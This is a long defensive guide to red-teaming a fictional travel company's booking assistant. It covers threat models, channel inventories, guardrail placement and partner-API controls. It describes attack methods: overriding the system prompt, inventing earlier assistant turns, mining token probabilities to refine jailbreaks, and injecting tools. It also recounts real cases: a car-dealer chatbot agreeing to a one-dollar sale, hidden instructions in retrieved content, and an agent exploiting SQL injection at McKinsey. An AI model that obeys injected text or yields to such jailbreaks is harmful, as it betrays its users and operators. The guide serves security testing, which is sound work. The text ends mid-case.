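# Red-teaming your own AI application before release: testing the API, the web interface and every other way in

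## What is tested when a team attacks its own AI application

Red-teaming an AI application means attacking it on purpose, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails before customers or criminals do. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the practice in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...", often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. An application is the whole product, made up of a language model (the base model) and the instructions, filters, tools, data and interface around it. Most companies that release such products buy access to a base model rather than train their own.

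The example throughout is an invented travel company that has built a booking assistant to answer customers' questions, look up their bookings and issue refunds. The base model belongs to an AI developer, which charges the travel company for each request. Customers use the assistant through a chat page on the company's website. Partner travel agencies use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send questions and receive answers without the page. The page and the API are two kinds of interface. A channel is a particular route to the assistant with its own settings, such as the chat page or the partner API. An endpoint is the network address to which a program sends its requests.

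### What the practice took from security testing

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency formed red teams to probe classified computer systems. In August 2023, thousands of visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by revealing a fake credit card number. Two months later, *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported some experts' complaint that typing clever requests into a chatbot is closer to stress-testing software than to breaking into a network.

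The attacker's point of view did carry over. In a later survey of 23 red-teaming tools, CSET compares the work to hiring people to break into a bank vault. The bank first has to decide which kind of burglar they should imitate. That choice determines whether they need lockpicks and rope to climb in at night or personnel files to talk a clerk into opening the door. If they try only the lockpicks and fail, the bank still doesn't know whether a clerk would let someone in. Security people call the written version of this decision a threat model. It states who might cause harm, by which route, with what means, and to whom.

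A penetration test also comes from security work, but it is narrower than red-teaming. Specialists look for ways into a company's computers, such as outdated software or a badly protected password, and report the ones that worked. It is usually clear whether an attack worked, and the same steps will usually work again the next day. Neither is true of attacks on a language model. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from a non-profit foundation for software security, explains that testers need statistics to tell a successful attack from ordinary variation because model output is probabilistic. The content of a reply matters too, since an assistant that insults a customer has failed even if nobody broke into anything.

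The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) advises testers to decide beforehand what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attempt, because an attack that fails once in testing may succeed later in operation. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 95% chance of failing on a single try and about a 36% chance of failing on all of twenty independent tries.

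A benchmark scores every model on the same fixed set of prompts, which makes models easy to compare. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of red teaming at Microsoft, argues that benchmarks measure only harms that somebody has already described, and that no set of benchmarks can cover the circumstances of every product. A public benchmark is unlikely to test whether the booking assistant will refund a non-refundable fare. A red team takes far more human effort, but it can test that right away.

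Automation has made this distinction less clear, because a program can now generate thousands of attacks and count the successes. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, the documentation of a testing tool, presents red-teaming as a quantitative measure of risk. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* warns against treating individual findings as a sign of how common a harm is, and puts systematic measurement after a first round of manual attacks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has called red-teaming a "qualitative approach" that can prepare for automated evaluation (quoted in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). Microsoft's order seems right for a new product, because the travel company has to discover what can go wrong before it can count how often it does.

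The term "red-teaming" is used so loosely that a buyer learns very little from a company's claim to have red-teamed its product if the company gives no details. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found no settled account of what red-teaming includes. They think it is valuable, but argue that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

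### Why a tested model does not make a tested application

The developer of the travel company's base model has probably already attacked that model, with more staff and money than the travel company will ever have. But the developer never saw the company's refund tool, customer records or partner API, so its testing didn't cover them. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, a well-tested model that runs on someone else's servers does not secure the system that calls it.

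Promptfoo separates dangers in the model itself from those that appear only after a company connects it to other systems or data. The first group includes hateful output, invented facts and leaks of personal details from the model's training data. The second includes hostile instructions in a document that the application retrieves, leaks from the company's own database and misuse of tools.

Two Microsoft cases show that testing an application can reveal flaws that testing its model alone would miss. In one, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined a video-processing application that relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common component. A specially made file could cause the server to send requests to internal resources that outsiders should never reach. Testing the language model would not have found this flaw, and the remedy was to update the component and run it in an isolated environment.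 In another operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. They then got the model to write a script that ran those functions, executed the script and extracted private user data. The model on its own would not have had those functions or that data.

Weaknesses in the model still matter if the application exposes them. The same team found a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared inside an image. The booking assistant may inherit such a weakness if it accepts photographs of tickets, but an attacker can't use it if the assistant accepts only text. Microsoft's guide therefore recommends testing both the base model, usually through an API endpoint, and the application, preferably through its user interface.

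It is harder to say how the findings divide between the two layers. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, reports that he mostly finds old security mistakes in a new setting, such as access rights far wider than the task requires. He gives no counts, and he works for a consultancy that sells tests of whole systems. The Microsoft team chose its case studies to illustrate lessons. Both sources are good evidence that failures outside the model occur and can be serious, but neither shows how often they occur.

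Majumdar and colleagues would go further and start red-teaming before the application is built. They think a red team's first job is to challenge the plan, which in this example means asking whether software should issue refunds at all. A team a few weeks from release will usually consider that question settled, but its own test results may give it reason to reconsider.

### The path of one message

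A guardrail is any measure meant to stop harmful input, output or action. Suppose a customer uses the chat page to ask the company to cancel and refund her May trip to Lisbon. Her message passes through eight places where the company can put a guardrail.

1. Code in her browser packs the text together with a token that identifies her session, and sends both to the company's endpoint. The page can limit the length of a message or reject certain words. A partner agency's program skips the page and sends its own request, with the agency's key.
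2. The company's server receives the request and checks the token or key. Here the company can turn away unknown callers, limit how many requests each may send, and ban accounts.
3. An input filter examines the text. It may be a list of forbidden terms or a second model that looks for attacks. A list that reads only text will miss a forbidden term inside a picture, as the Japan AI Safety Institute notes.
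4. The server adds the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions: discuss only travel, say, and refund only refundable fares. The two parts reach the model joined together, so the company's rules and the customer's words arrive as one run of text.
5. The base model produces its output. Its training is a guardrail too, since the developer will have trained it to refuse some requests and perhaps to give the system prompt priority over the user's message.
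6. The output may be a request to use a tool, here to look up the Lisbon booking. The company's code carries this out and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again, this time producing a request for a refund. Before paying, the code can check that the booking belongs to this customer and that the fare is refundable, and it can pass large sums to an employee.
7. An output filter examines the finished reply, for example for other customers' details.
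8. The page displays the reply and can decline to load links or images from unknown addresses. On the partner API this last step is out of the company's hands, because the agency's software does the displaying.

Some of these places offer much stronger protection than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume a model that receives untrusted input can produce any output. If so, the system prompt and the model's training make a wrongful refund rarer, but only the check in step 6 can rule it out, because ordinary code compares two customer numbers and nothing written in the conversation can change how the comparison works. That code may contain a bug, so it needs testing too. When an attack fails, testers should record which guardrail stopped it, because if only the model's refusal kept a stranger from the Lisbon booking, a different phrasing may succeed later.

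### Checks that run only in the page

Step 1 is suspect for a different reason. A web page's code runs on the visitor's computer, where the visitor can read, change or ignore it. Suppose the travel company relies on the page to limit messages to 500 characters and block a list of words. A customer who types a longer message sees an error, but someone who writes a short program to send requests straight to the endpoint avoids both checks, because the program never runs the page's code. The server receives a correctly formed request with a valid session token, and nothing in the request shows whether the checks ran.

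Partner agencies bypass the web page without any ill intent, since their software never loads it. If the word list exists only on that page, it doesn't apply to requests sent through the partner API.

Such checks are still worth having because they give honest customers an instant explanation and spare the server some useless traffic. For protection, though, the company has to repeat them on the server, at step 2 or later, where every request must pass. Because of these checks, a tester who attacks only through the chat page may record an attack as blocked when the server would have accepted it.

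### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and guardrail failures

A jailbreak is user input that gets the system to do what its guardrails should prevent. The best-known harmless case involves a ChatGPT-based customer-service chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website. According to Promptfoo, a visitor named Chris Bakke gave the chatbot a new objective and got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar. This kind of attack embarrasses the owner of a chatbot that can only talk, but it could also lose money for the owner of the booking assistant, which can make payments.

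In a prompt injection, hostile instructions reach the model inside content, such as a web page or a file, and turn it against its user or developer. For example, a hotel owner could hide a sentence in his hotel's online description telling any AI system to praise the hotel. When a customer asks a booking assistant to compare that hotel with two others, the assistant retrieves the descriptions and gives his a glowing recommendation. The customer had no part in the attack and has no reason to suspect it.

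Guardrail failure is the wider term, covering every case in which a guardrail lets through what it should have stopped, with or without an attacker. For example, the company may not want its assistant to give visa advice, but its filter for this recognises only English. A customer who asks about visas in Portuguese gets an answer without trying to evade the filter. Red teams therefore need people who behave like ordinary customers as well as people who behave like attackers.

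Other writers make these distinctions differently. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls hostile text that a user types "direct" prompt injection and hostile text in retrieved content "indirect". Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* cites a 2025 OWASP list that treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as related concepts. When reading any test report, it helps to check who wrote the hostile text and how it entered the application.

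OWASP's newest ranking of risks, published in August 2026, is probably best read with the broad sense in mind. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports fairly few recorded incidents. The ranking is based on practitioners' judgement, so it reflects what they fear more than what has happened so far. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency third, which means giving a system more power to act than its task needs. A refund tool that accepts any booking number from any caller would be a clear example, and the travel company can look for it before anyone writes an attack prompt.

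## Listing every way in and writing a threat model for each

A refund tool with too much power does harm only if somebody can reach it, so the red team's first task is to find every route to it. The travel company's managers would name two, the chat page and the partner API. Its engineers will probably name several more when they look at a network diagram.

### Making the inventory

The Japan AI Safety Institute has the red team collect system and network diagrams first, then trace how information passes between the model and the other components. Diagrams go out of date, so the team should also check the servers' own records to see which addresses received requests last month and which API keys still work. For the booking assistant, the search might turn up these channels as well:

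- the endpoint behind the chat page, which a program can call directly
- a mobile app, which some customers never update, so that last year's version still calls an older endpoint
- a chat widget that a hotel chain has embedded in its own website
- a staging server, the copy on which developers try out changes, perhaps with a weak password and real customer records
- a connector (a ready-made link to another service) that lets the company's staff question the assistant from their email program
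- everything the model reads, including hotel descriptions, web pages and the tickets that customers upload

Testers can easily leave out the material that the model reads, such as a hotel description, because nobody logs in through it. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that a filter on typed prompts may miss an attack that arrives in a retrieved document. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a prompt injection of this kind against an assistant that summarises a user's email. The scammer needs an email address but no account on the application.

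Stored conversations can be a way in too. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that if an application keeps training its model on them, an attacker can plant false data that later makes the system misbehave. If the booking assistant is trained this way, every customer who chats with it can add to its training data.

For each channel, the team then answers five questions.

1. Who can reach it? The Japanese guide separates attackers who come over the Internet from those inside an office or a data centre, and it counts employees among them. The staff connector belongs in the inventory for that reason.
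2. What do they control? A customer on the chat page controls the words of her message and any file she attaches. A partner agency's program composes the whole request, and the company may also let the agency add standing instructions of its own.
3. Which model version and which guardrails apply? The answer has to come from the settings of that particular channel.
4. What comes back? The chat page may show one sentence where the API returns the full booking record, or an error message that names an internal function.
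5. What can the system do? This means every tool it can use and the permissions each tool has. A staff version might be able to refund any booking, while the customer version can refund only the customer's own.

"Unknown" is a useful answer at this stage. If nobody knows which filters apply to the hotel chain's widget, someone should find out before a tester spends a day on it.

### One product name, several systems

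The same model name can refer to different versions in different products. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex and its ChatGPT Work service kept the older versions under the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the versions by their month of release, August or July. Two testers who attacked "GPT-5.6 Sol" that week, one in ChatGPT and one in Codex, would have attacked different versions of the model.

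ChatGPT also varied between users. People on the free and Go plans got a new default model, while Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol with a slider for how much effort it puts into a reply. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest effort setting because most use happens there, and it tested for disallowed content without the finished product's surrounding safeguards. Users OpenAI believes are under 18 also get stricter limits on sexual content and gore. A tester using an adult's paid account with the slider at maximum is therefore testing a combination that the published safety scores don't cover.

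In an earlier version of ChatGPT, the model could change during a single session. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sent each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Through the API, developers could call the reasoning model directly and choose among three sizes. When OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on requests for help with non-violent crime, the reasoning model responded safely 99.5% of the time and the fast model 93.4%, so the fast model failed about thirteen times as often. A tester who didn't know which model had answered could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

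Two names can also refer to one model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Guardrails can differ even under a single name, as when xAI's chatbot Grok had a restriction on one channel but not on another.

The travel company could easily create such differences itself, for example by saving money with a smaller model for visitors who haven't logged in. A small model may not understand instructions in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste resources. The larger model may decode such instructions easily. When the same team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions better, which makes a model more helpful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. If the guest version passes a test, that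 is therefore only weak evidence that the version for logged-in customers would pass too.

The inventory needs the exact model version, the date, the system prompt, the active filters and the type of account. Some applications use one model to write search queries, another to compose the answer and a third to inspect it. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises listing each model separately.

### The booking assistant in three situations

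The answers to the five questions depend heavily on which interfaces the company offers. The table shows the answers for the same assistant when the company offers only the partner API, only web pages, or both.

| | API only | Web UI only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels to list | Partner API, staging server, content the model reads | Chat page, the endpoint behind it, hotel chain's widget, staging server, content the model reads, customers' uploads | All of these |
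| Who can reach it | Partner agencies, their staff and customers, anyone who steals a key | Anyone who opens the page | Both groups, and some people through both channels |
| What they control | Agency: the whole request. Agency's customer: whatever text the agency passes on | Typed text and uploads, or the whole request for someone who writes a program | Whichever of these suits the attack |
| Model and guardrails | Company's server-side guardrails, plus any that the agency adds | Checks in the page and guardrails on the server | Possibly different versions, prompts and filters, so one entry per channel |
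| What comes back | Data for the agency's software to display | A reply that the company's own page displays | The page may hide details that the API returns |
| What the system can do | Look up and refund bookings made through that agency | Look up and refund the logged-in customer's bookings | Use one refund tool with two sets of permission checks |
| A threat model to start from | An agency's customer obtains another client's booking details | A stranger with a new account obtains another customer's booking details | Someone uses information from one channel to get past a check on the other |

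For the API, the main difficulty is identifying the traveller. A key proves which agency is calling, but only the agency knows which traveller it is calling for. On the chat page, the company's code can check whether the customer number on the Lisbon booking matches that of the person asking. On the API, it can check only whether the booking belongs to the agency, unless the company requires agencies to pass on proof of the traveller's identity. The threat model therefore has to include a traveller who uses an agency's chat window to ask about another client of the same agency.

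Even if the company advertises the product as "web UI only", the page still needs an endpoint, so this threat model has to include visitors who write a program as well as those who type. There are also far more potential attackers than on the partner API, because anyone can open an account without signing a contract.

Offering both interfaces creates a further danger. Suppose the API returns a booking reference with every answer, and the chat page accepts a booking reference as proof of identity. Each decision may have looked reasonable on its own, but together they let a dishonest agency employee pose as a customer on the chat page and claim that customer's refund. A team that tests each interface against its own threat model could miss this, so it needs another threat model for the combination.

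### How a threat model limits a test

According to CSET, the threat model "bounds the scope of the evaluation", meaning that it settles which kinds of test are fair, and determines how to judge what the system does. In one of CSET's examples, a company's AI assistant can read and send email and has access to private data. Attackers who know something about the system hide instructions that make it send them the data. In another, ordinary people use a general chatbot with some knowledge of law. They rely on false legal advice from it and may face a fine for using that advice in court, although nobody has attacked the system. A confident error about contract law is a failure under the second threat model, but a tester working from the first would have no reason to look for it.

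Bullwinkel and colleagues break an attack down into the system, the actor, the steps of the attack, the weakness it exploits and the impact. CSET also records what the system has permission to do and which defences might help. A team could use either form, but the order it fills in the parts matters. Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft starts with the impact and works back to the paths that could lead there, because this is more likely to produce findings about real risks than starting with attack techniques.

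For the travel company, one such impact is that somebody learns when another customer will be away from home. Working back from that impact, the team finds several channels where it could happen. For the chat page, the threat model might be that a person with an ordinary customer account, using only that page, tries to get details of someone else's booking. The attack succeeds if any reply contains a name, date or destination from another customer's booking.

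Under this two-sentence threat model, testers may lie about who they are, change languages or keep the conversation going for an hour. They may not call the endpoint with a program or borrow an employee's login, since those attacks belong to other threat models. A reply that invents a booking for a customer who doesn't exist would be a fault worth reporting, but it wouldn't count as a successful attack here.

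The testers' access should resemble the attacker's. CSET suggests checking whether a software tool meets this condition before using it, and a tool that sends prompts straight to the base model would not meet it for the chat-page threat model above. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues' survey examined whether the evaluators in each exercise had details of how the model worked, and at what stage of the model's life cycle they tested it. The travel company can ask both questions about its own plan. A tester who has read the system prompt may find flaws faster than a customer would, which is helpful, but the notes should record that she had read it.

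A narrow threat model can also make an application seem safer than it is. CSET warns that testing with a tool that tricks a company's assistant into emailing out secrets doesn't fully measure the risk that the same assistant will destroy digital infrastructure on its own. The second risk involves an honest user and a different kind of harm, so it needs its own threat model.

### What the Singaporean and Japanese guides ask for

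Both guides call for considerable work before anyone writes an attack, but they have opposite starting points. IMDA's kit, which draws on tests by more than 30 companies, starts by having the team list the common ways people will use the application. The team checks which of five risks apply to each use: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. It then decides which of these risks are serious enough to matter, usually because a bad output could damage the company's reputation or break the law.

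One of the kit's examples is CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills. CREX decided its main risk was a wrong emissions figure, since the product's purpose is to produce those figures. It also listed leaks of clients' data and attempts to make the software report zero emissions.

The Japan AI Safety Institute starts by asking where the model comes from, what the application does with the model's output, which sources it reads and which defences are already in place. It also asks about limits on API requests and any red-teaming by other organisations. The team also lists possible attackers and the places from which they could attack. Finally, it decides whether to test the live service or a copy. Testing the live service can disrupt it for customers, but results from a copy may differ from those from the live service.

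For a product with several channels, the Japanese order seems the better starting point, because a list of common uses will leave out an old endpoint that no customer is supposed to call. The Singaporean questions are more useful afterwards, when the team has a long list of channels and must decide which failures would hurt someone.

The guides mostly agree. Both recommend testing the complete application with help from people who know the business, and both treat documents and web pages that the model reads as possible entry points for an attack. Both also say the company should judge for itself how much harm a failure would do. IMDA says that no universal pass mark can exist, and that each organisation should set its own before testing begins so that it can't change the mark after seeing the results.

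IMDA and the Japanese guide differ over insiders. IMDA suggests that data leaks and adversarial prompts could be less of a concern for an internal medical chatbot because outsiders can't reach it. The Japanese guide lists end users within the organisation, development workers and privileged administrators as possible attackers. One of IMDA's own case studies supports the Japanese view. When a manufacturing firm had its internal chatbot tested, data leakage was a critical concern, and the testers found that guardrails that held in English could fail in Chinese. The travel company would be unwise to drop the staff connector from its list just because customers can't use it.

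The team can mostly choose how finely to divide the channels. In the Japanese guide's broad scheme, a website and a mobile app would both count as access "via the Internet". Changi Airport in Singapore has a chatbot on its website and in its mobile app. IMDA's account of testing it lists six categories of harmful behaviour and doesn't distinguish between the two platforms. One test may have been enough if both platforms send the same requests to the same system, which is something to establish in the inventory.

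### Which channel to test first

A team with two weeks can't test every channel thoroughly. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends concentrating on attacks that are likely to succeed or would do great damage. IMDA suggests that damage tends to be greater when the application is open to the public or connected to other systems, and that failures are more likely when its output triggers actions that no person reviews. A refund tool on a public chat page has all of these features.

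To compare channels, the travel company could score each from 1 to 3 on severity (the worst that could happen), reach (how many people could try) and ease (how little skill they would need), then multiply the three scores. The scores below are invented. The last two columns show how each result would change if one assumption were wrong.

| Channel | Severity | Reach | Ease | Product | Doubtful assumption | Product if it is wrong |
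|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page and its endpoint | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | An attacker could obtain refunds as well as booking details | 18 |
| Hotel descriptions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 | The model can't issue refunds while reading them | 18 |
| Partner API | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | No agency has lost its key | 12 |
| Staging server | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | It holds only invented customers | 9 |

The products are useful only for sorting; the chat page isn't nine times as dangerous as the staging server. No single correction would move the chat page out of first place, so the team can start there with some confidence. The order of the rest is less certain: a lost key would make the partner API's score equal to that of the hotel descriptions, and real customer records on the staging server would raise its score above the partner API's original one.

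Ease belongs in the formula because attackers tend to use simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Apruzzese and colleagues' study of 100 phishing pages that appeared to have evaded an automated detector, mostly through crude tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a logo. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that handwritten jailbreaks circulate far more widely on online forums than the text strings researchers generate by computer. They therefore recommend trying simple techniques first, which also suits a team short of time.

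One objection to such rankings is that they rest on guesses about attackers. Nobody at the travel company knows how many people would want a stranger's travel dates, or which agency will be careless with its key. CSET says that there is little data or detailed theory for assessing new risks from AI, some of them catastrophic, and that policymakers often resort to experts' best guesses. It also reports widespread disagreement about the risk of malicious use. A wrongful refund is a much smaller risk, but the company also lacks data, because its unreleased product has no record of attacks. The phishing study is evidence about people who evade detectors, who may not resemble the people who would attack a booking assistant.

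Guesses of this kind can also affect the pass mark. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. IMDA says this partly reflects the view that most users are benign and unlikely to try sophisticated or persistent attacks.

The objection is strong for reach but weaker for the other factors. An engineer can check the company's own system to see whether the staging server holds real customer records, or whether the model can issue refunds while it reads a hotel description. The team can roughly estimate how easy an attack would be by spending an hour on simple attacks against each channel before it settles the scores.

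The company still has to guess the number and motives of the attackers. Giving every channel at least a small test, however low its score, offers some protection against a bad guess. IMDA recommends much the same for risks that an organisation considers immaterial. If there isn't time to test every channel, the team should name the untested ones in its report.

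## What API access lets an attacker do

A program that calls an API may be able to write the system prompt, make up earlier parts of the conversation and send thousands of requests an hour, unlike a person on the chat page. Which of these an attacker can do depends on whose API the program calls. The booking assistant involves two APIs, and "the API" could mean either.

### The provider's API and the partner API

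The provider's API belongs to the developer of the base model, and the travel company's server calls it with a secret key. The partner API belongs to the travel company. Partner agencies call it with keys the company has issued them, and the company's server then makes its own request to the provider.

The provider offers many settings because developers need them to build products. A partner agency needs hardly any of them. But a developer in a hurry might build the partner API as a pass-through, which adds the company's secret key to whatever the agency sends and forwards it to the provider. This would work well in a demonstration, but it would also give every agency, and anyone who steals an agency's key, as much control over the model as the company has.

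Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), advice from a company that carries out such tests, makes the provider responsible for securing its own endpoints. The customer has to protect its keys, handle the output safely, and monitor use to avoid a large bill. The travel company also has to check which bookings an agency may see, because the provider can't know this.

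A thief who gets hold of the company's provider key can talk to the base model without the system prompt, the company's filters or the refund tool. The key doesn't give access to any bookings, but the thief can run up charges and break the provider's rules in the company's name. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), since 5 November customers have been able to limit requests to a list of approved network addresses. In October, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a company identify the end customer behind each request, so that a ban can apply to that customer instead of the whole company. *Create a model response*, a reference page for OpenAI's API, describes a similar identifier for detecting users who break OpenAI's rules. The travel company's server should fill in these fields, because an agency that could choose the identifier could blame its misuse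 on somebody else.

### Instructions and conversation history

Both providers have a field for the system prompt. If the partner API passed this field on, an agency could replace the company's rules with its own. A model trained to prioritise the system prompt over the user's message would then give that priority to the attacker's text. The team should send the partner API a request with its own system prompt and see whether the assistant's behaviour changes.

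The company's server can also drop the system prompt by accident. When a request to OpenAI continues an earlier response by including that response's ID, the earlier instructions don't carry over. A server that sends the instructions only with a customer's first message would run the rest of the conversation without them. A tester can catch this by asking for visa advice in the first message and again in the third.

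A caller can also mislead the model by inventing its earlier replies. Anthropic's main API keeps no record of a conversation between requests, so the caller sends all the earlier turns each time, including the model's own. An invented reply might show, for example, that the assistant has already confirmed the traveller's identity when nobody has. Such replies weaken the model's refusals and any rule that depends on earlier turns. They also get past an input filter that reads only the newest message.

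OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because restrictions that hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth. A caller who can write the conversation history can make up the earlier turns and start at the tenth. The travel company can prevent this by storing each conversation on its server and accepting only a new message and a conversation number. The team then has to check that one agency can't continue another agency's conversation by supplying that conversation's number.

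Anthropic has closed part of this route in its newer models. Older models would continue a reply that the caller had begun, a feature called prefill. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists prefill as an error on Claude Fable 5.1, and prefill can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Since 9 November, Fable 5.2 has rejected requests in which the caller changed earlier content and then sent back a later "thinking block", a piece of the model's recorded reasoning. Anthropic says this check applies only to requests that contain such a block, so the travel company can't rely on it to prove that a history is genuine.

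### Settings, extra outputs and tools

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probabilities. A higher temperature setting makes the choice more random, and OpenAI's scale runs from 0 to 2. If the team measures the refusal rate at 0.2 and an agency can set the temperature to 1.5, the rate may not hold for that agency.

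The temperature setting is disappearing, though OpenAI's reference page still lists it. LiteLLM's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation of a tool that connects applications to many models, warns that OpenAI rejects temperature in requests to that model. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from its Python library in August, and Haiku 5.5 can return an error for them. Astra instead has a setting for reasoning effort, with five levels from low to max in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's guide to the model explains how a caller can change the level during a conversation. The company should lock the level on its server and test at that level. It can send one request for each setting to find out which ones its model accepts.

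OpenAI's reference page also has an option to return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities. Suppose the model refuses two differently worded requests for another customer's destination. The attempts look equally unsuccessful on the chat page, but the probabilities might show that the refusal was 99% likely the first time and 80% likely the second, so the attacker would build on the second wording. This speeds up the search for a jailbreak, which weakens any protection that relies on the model refusing. CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, a reseller's overview, says OpenAI advises developers to remove this option for Astra. A reseller is a weak source for this, so it is another setting to try directly.

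A more immediate danger for the booking assistant is an option that adds raw file search results to the response. An output filter that reads only the finished reply would miss a passenger list in those results. The team should check the complete response from the partner API, and the server should return only the fields agencies need.

Tool definitions give the model each tool's name, purpose and required information. A caller of OpenAI's API can define its own functions, switch on built-in tools such as web search, and connect outside services. If a caller defines a refund function, the model can only request the refund, and the travel company's code has to carry it out. But if that code carries out any request with the right function name, an agency could rewrite the definition to remove a warning about non-refundable fares. It could also connect an outside service and try to get the model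 to send customer data there. To test for this, the tester adds a harmless tool to a request and checks whether the model can use it.

OpenAI also lets the caller specify which tool the model should use, so the model can't decide against using it. Anthropic no longer allows forced tool calls on several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Since October, its customers have been able to switch off web fetch, the tool that retrieves web pages, for their whole organisation. Any request that includes the tool then fails, even if a fault in the partner API let an agency add it.

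Two more settings on OpenAI's reference page would matter if the partner API were a pass-through. One configures moderation, a filter on input and output, so a caller might be able to leave it out. The other selects the model from about 110 names, some due for shutdown, so an agency could pick an old model that the travel company had never tested.

### Number and speed of attempts

A defense that works only most of the time is weaker when an attacker can repeat attempts quickly and easily. Suppose one attempt in a thousand gets past both the model's training and the filters. If attempts are independent, 5,000 of them have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success. A person making one attempt a minute would need more than 83 hours to make that many, while a program sending ten a second would need a little over eight minutes.

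A program can also call the endpoint behind the chat page, but there the company can limit each account to the number of messages one person would send. An agency's key may send messages for hundreds of travellers, so its limit has to be much higher. The company could require agencies to identify the traveller behind each message and then limit each traveller separately, but a dishonest agency could invent travellers. The company should therefore also watch for keys with an unusual number of refusals or blocked messages. The team can test both measures by deliberately exceeding a traveller's limit and by triggering many refusals and blocks on one key.

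Limiting the number of requests does little to limit their size. In October, Anthropic raised the maximum request size on its own API from 32 to 128 megabytes, and its reference page lists a limit of 100,000 messages per request. The partner API needs its own limits on length and spending.

Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *MetaBreak* that the jailbreak they describe doesn't apply to chatbots backed by proprietary models but can reach such models through a web API. They tried it on only two web APIs, which is enough to justify testing the partner API separately but not to estimate how often chatbot and API access differ.

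### What the partner API should accept

For the booking assistant, the server should build each request to the provider from scratch, using a short list of what agencies may send. Removing known dangerous fields from the agency's request is less reliable because providers keep adding new ones. In September, Anthropic began a trial that lets developers define a tool inside a system message mid-conversation. If the company running the assistant had joined the trial, a server that deleted only the usual field for tools would have let such a definition through.

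| Control | What the agency may send | What the server fixes | What the tester tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A choice of language and the agency's name | All rules on topics, bookings and refunds | A replacement system prompt |
| History | A new message and a conversation number | Roles and earlier turns | An invented reply from the assistant |
| Model and settings | Nothing | Model version, reasoning effort, temperature if accepted | An older model's name |
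| Extra outputs | Nothing | The reply and a few booking fields | A request for token probabilities |
| Tools | Nothing | Definitions and permissions | A new tool, then a forced refund |
| Filters | Nothing | Filters on input and output | A request that tries to switch them off |
| Volume | Ordinary traffic | Limits for each agency and traveller, and on size | Traffic just above each limit |

When an agency sends a field that isn't allowed, returning an error message is better than silently ignoring it. An honest agency learns what it did wrong, and a tester can see at once that the server rejected the field.

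Some agencies will want more than a choice of language. One that specialises in pilgrimages might want to write its own standing instructions. The company could pass that text to the model below its own rules, with no more authority than a customer's message. If it also let agencies choose among three models and two levels of reasoning effort, it would have six combinations to test instead of one. With the product still weeks from release, that seems a good reason to offer few options and add more when an agency asks.

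### Faults in the endpoints

A carefully designed list doesn't help if an old endpoint doesn't enforce it. Such faults are well known in ordinary web software, and a case from March 2026 suggests how serious they can be in an AI application. CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, directed its own AI agent at Lilli, an internal assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey hadn't hired CodeWall, which cited McKinsey's public policy on reporting security flaws.

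CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public API documentation covering more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 stored users' search queries in a database. Its code handled the contents of each query safely but inserted the names of the data fields directly into a database command. This let a caller write part of the command, a flaw known as SQL injection. The error messages revealed how the command worked, and after fifteen rounds the agent was receiving live data. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and change the entire database, including 46.5 million chat messages.

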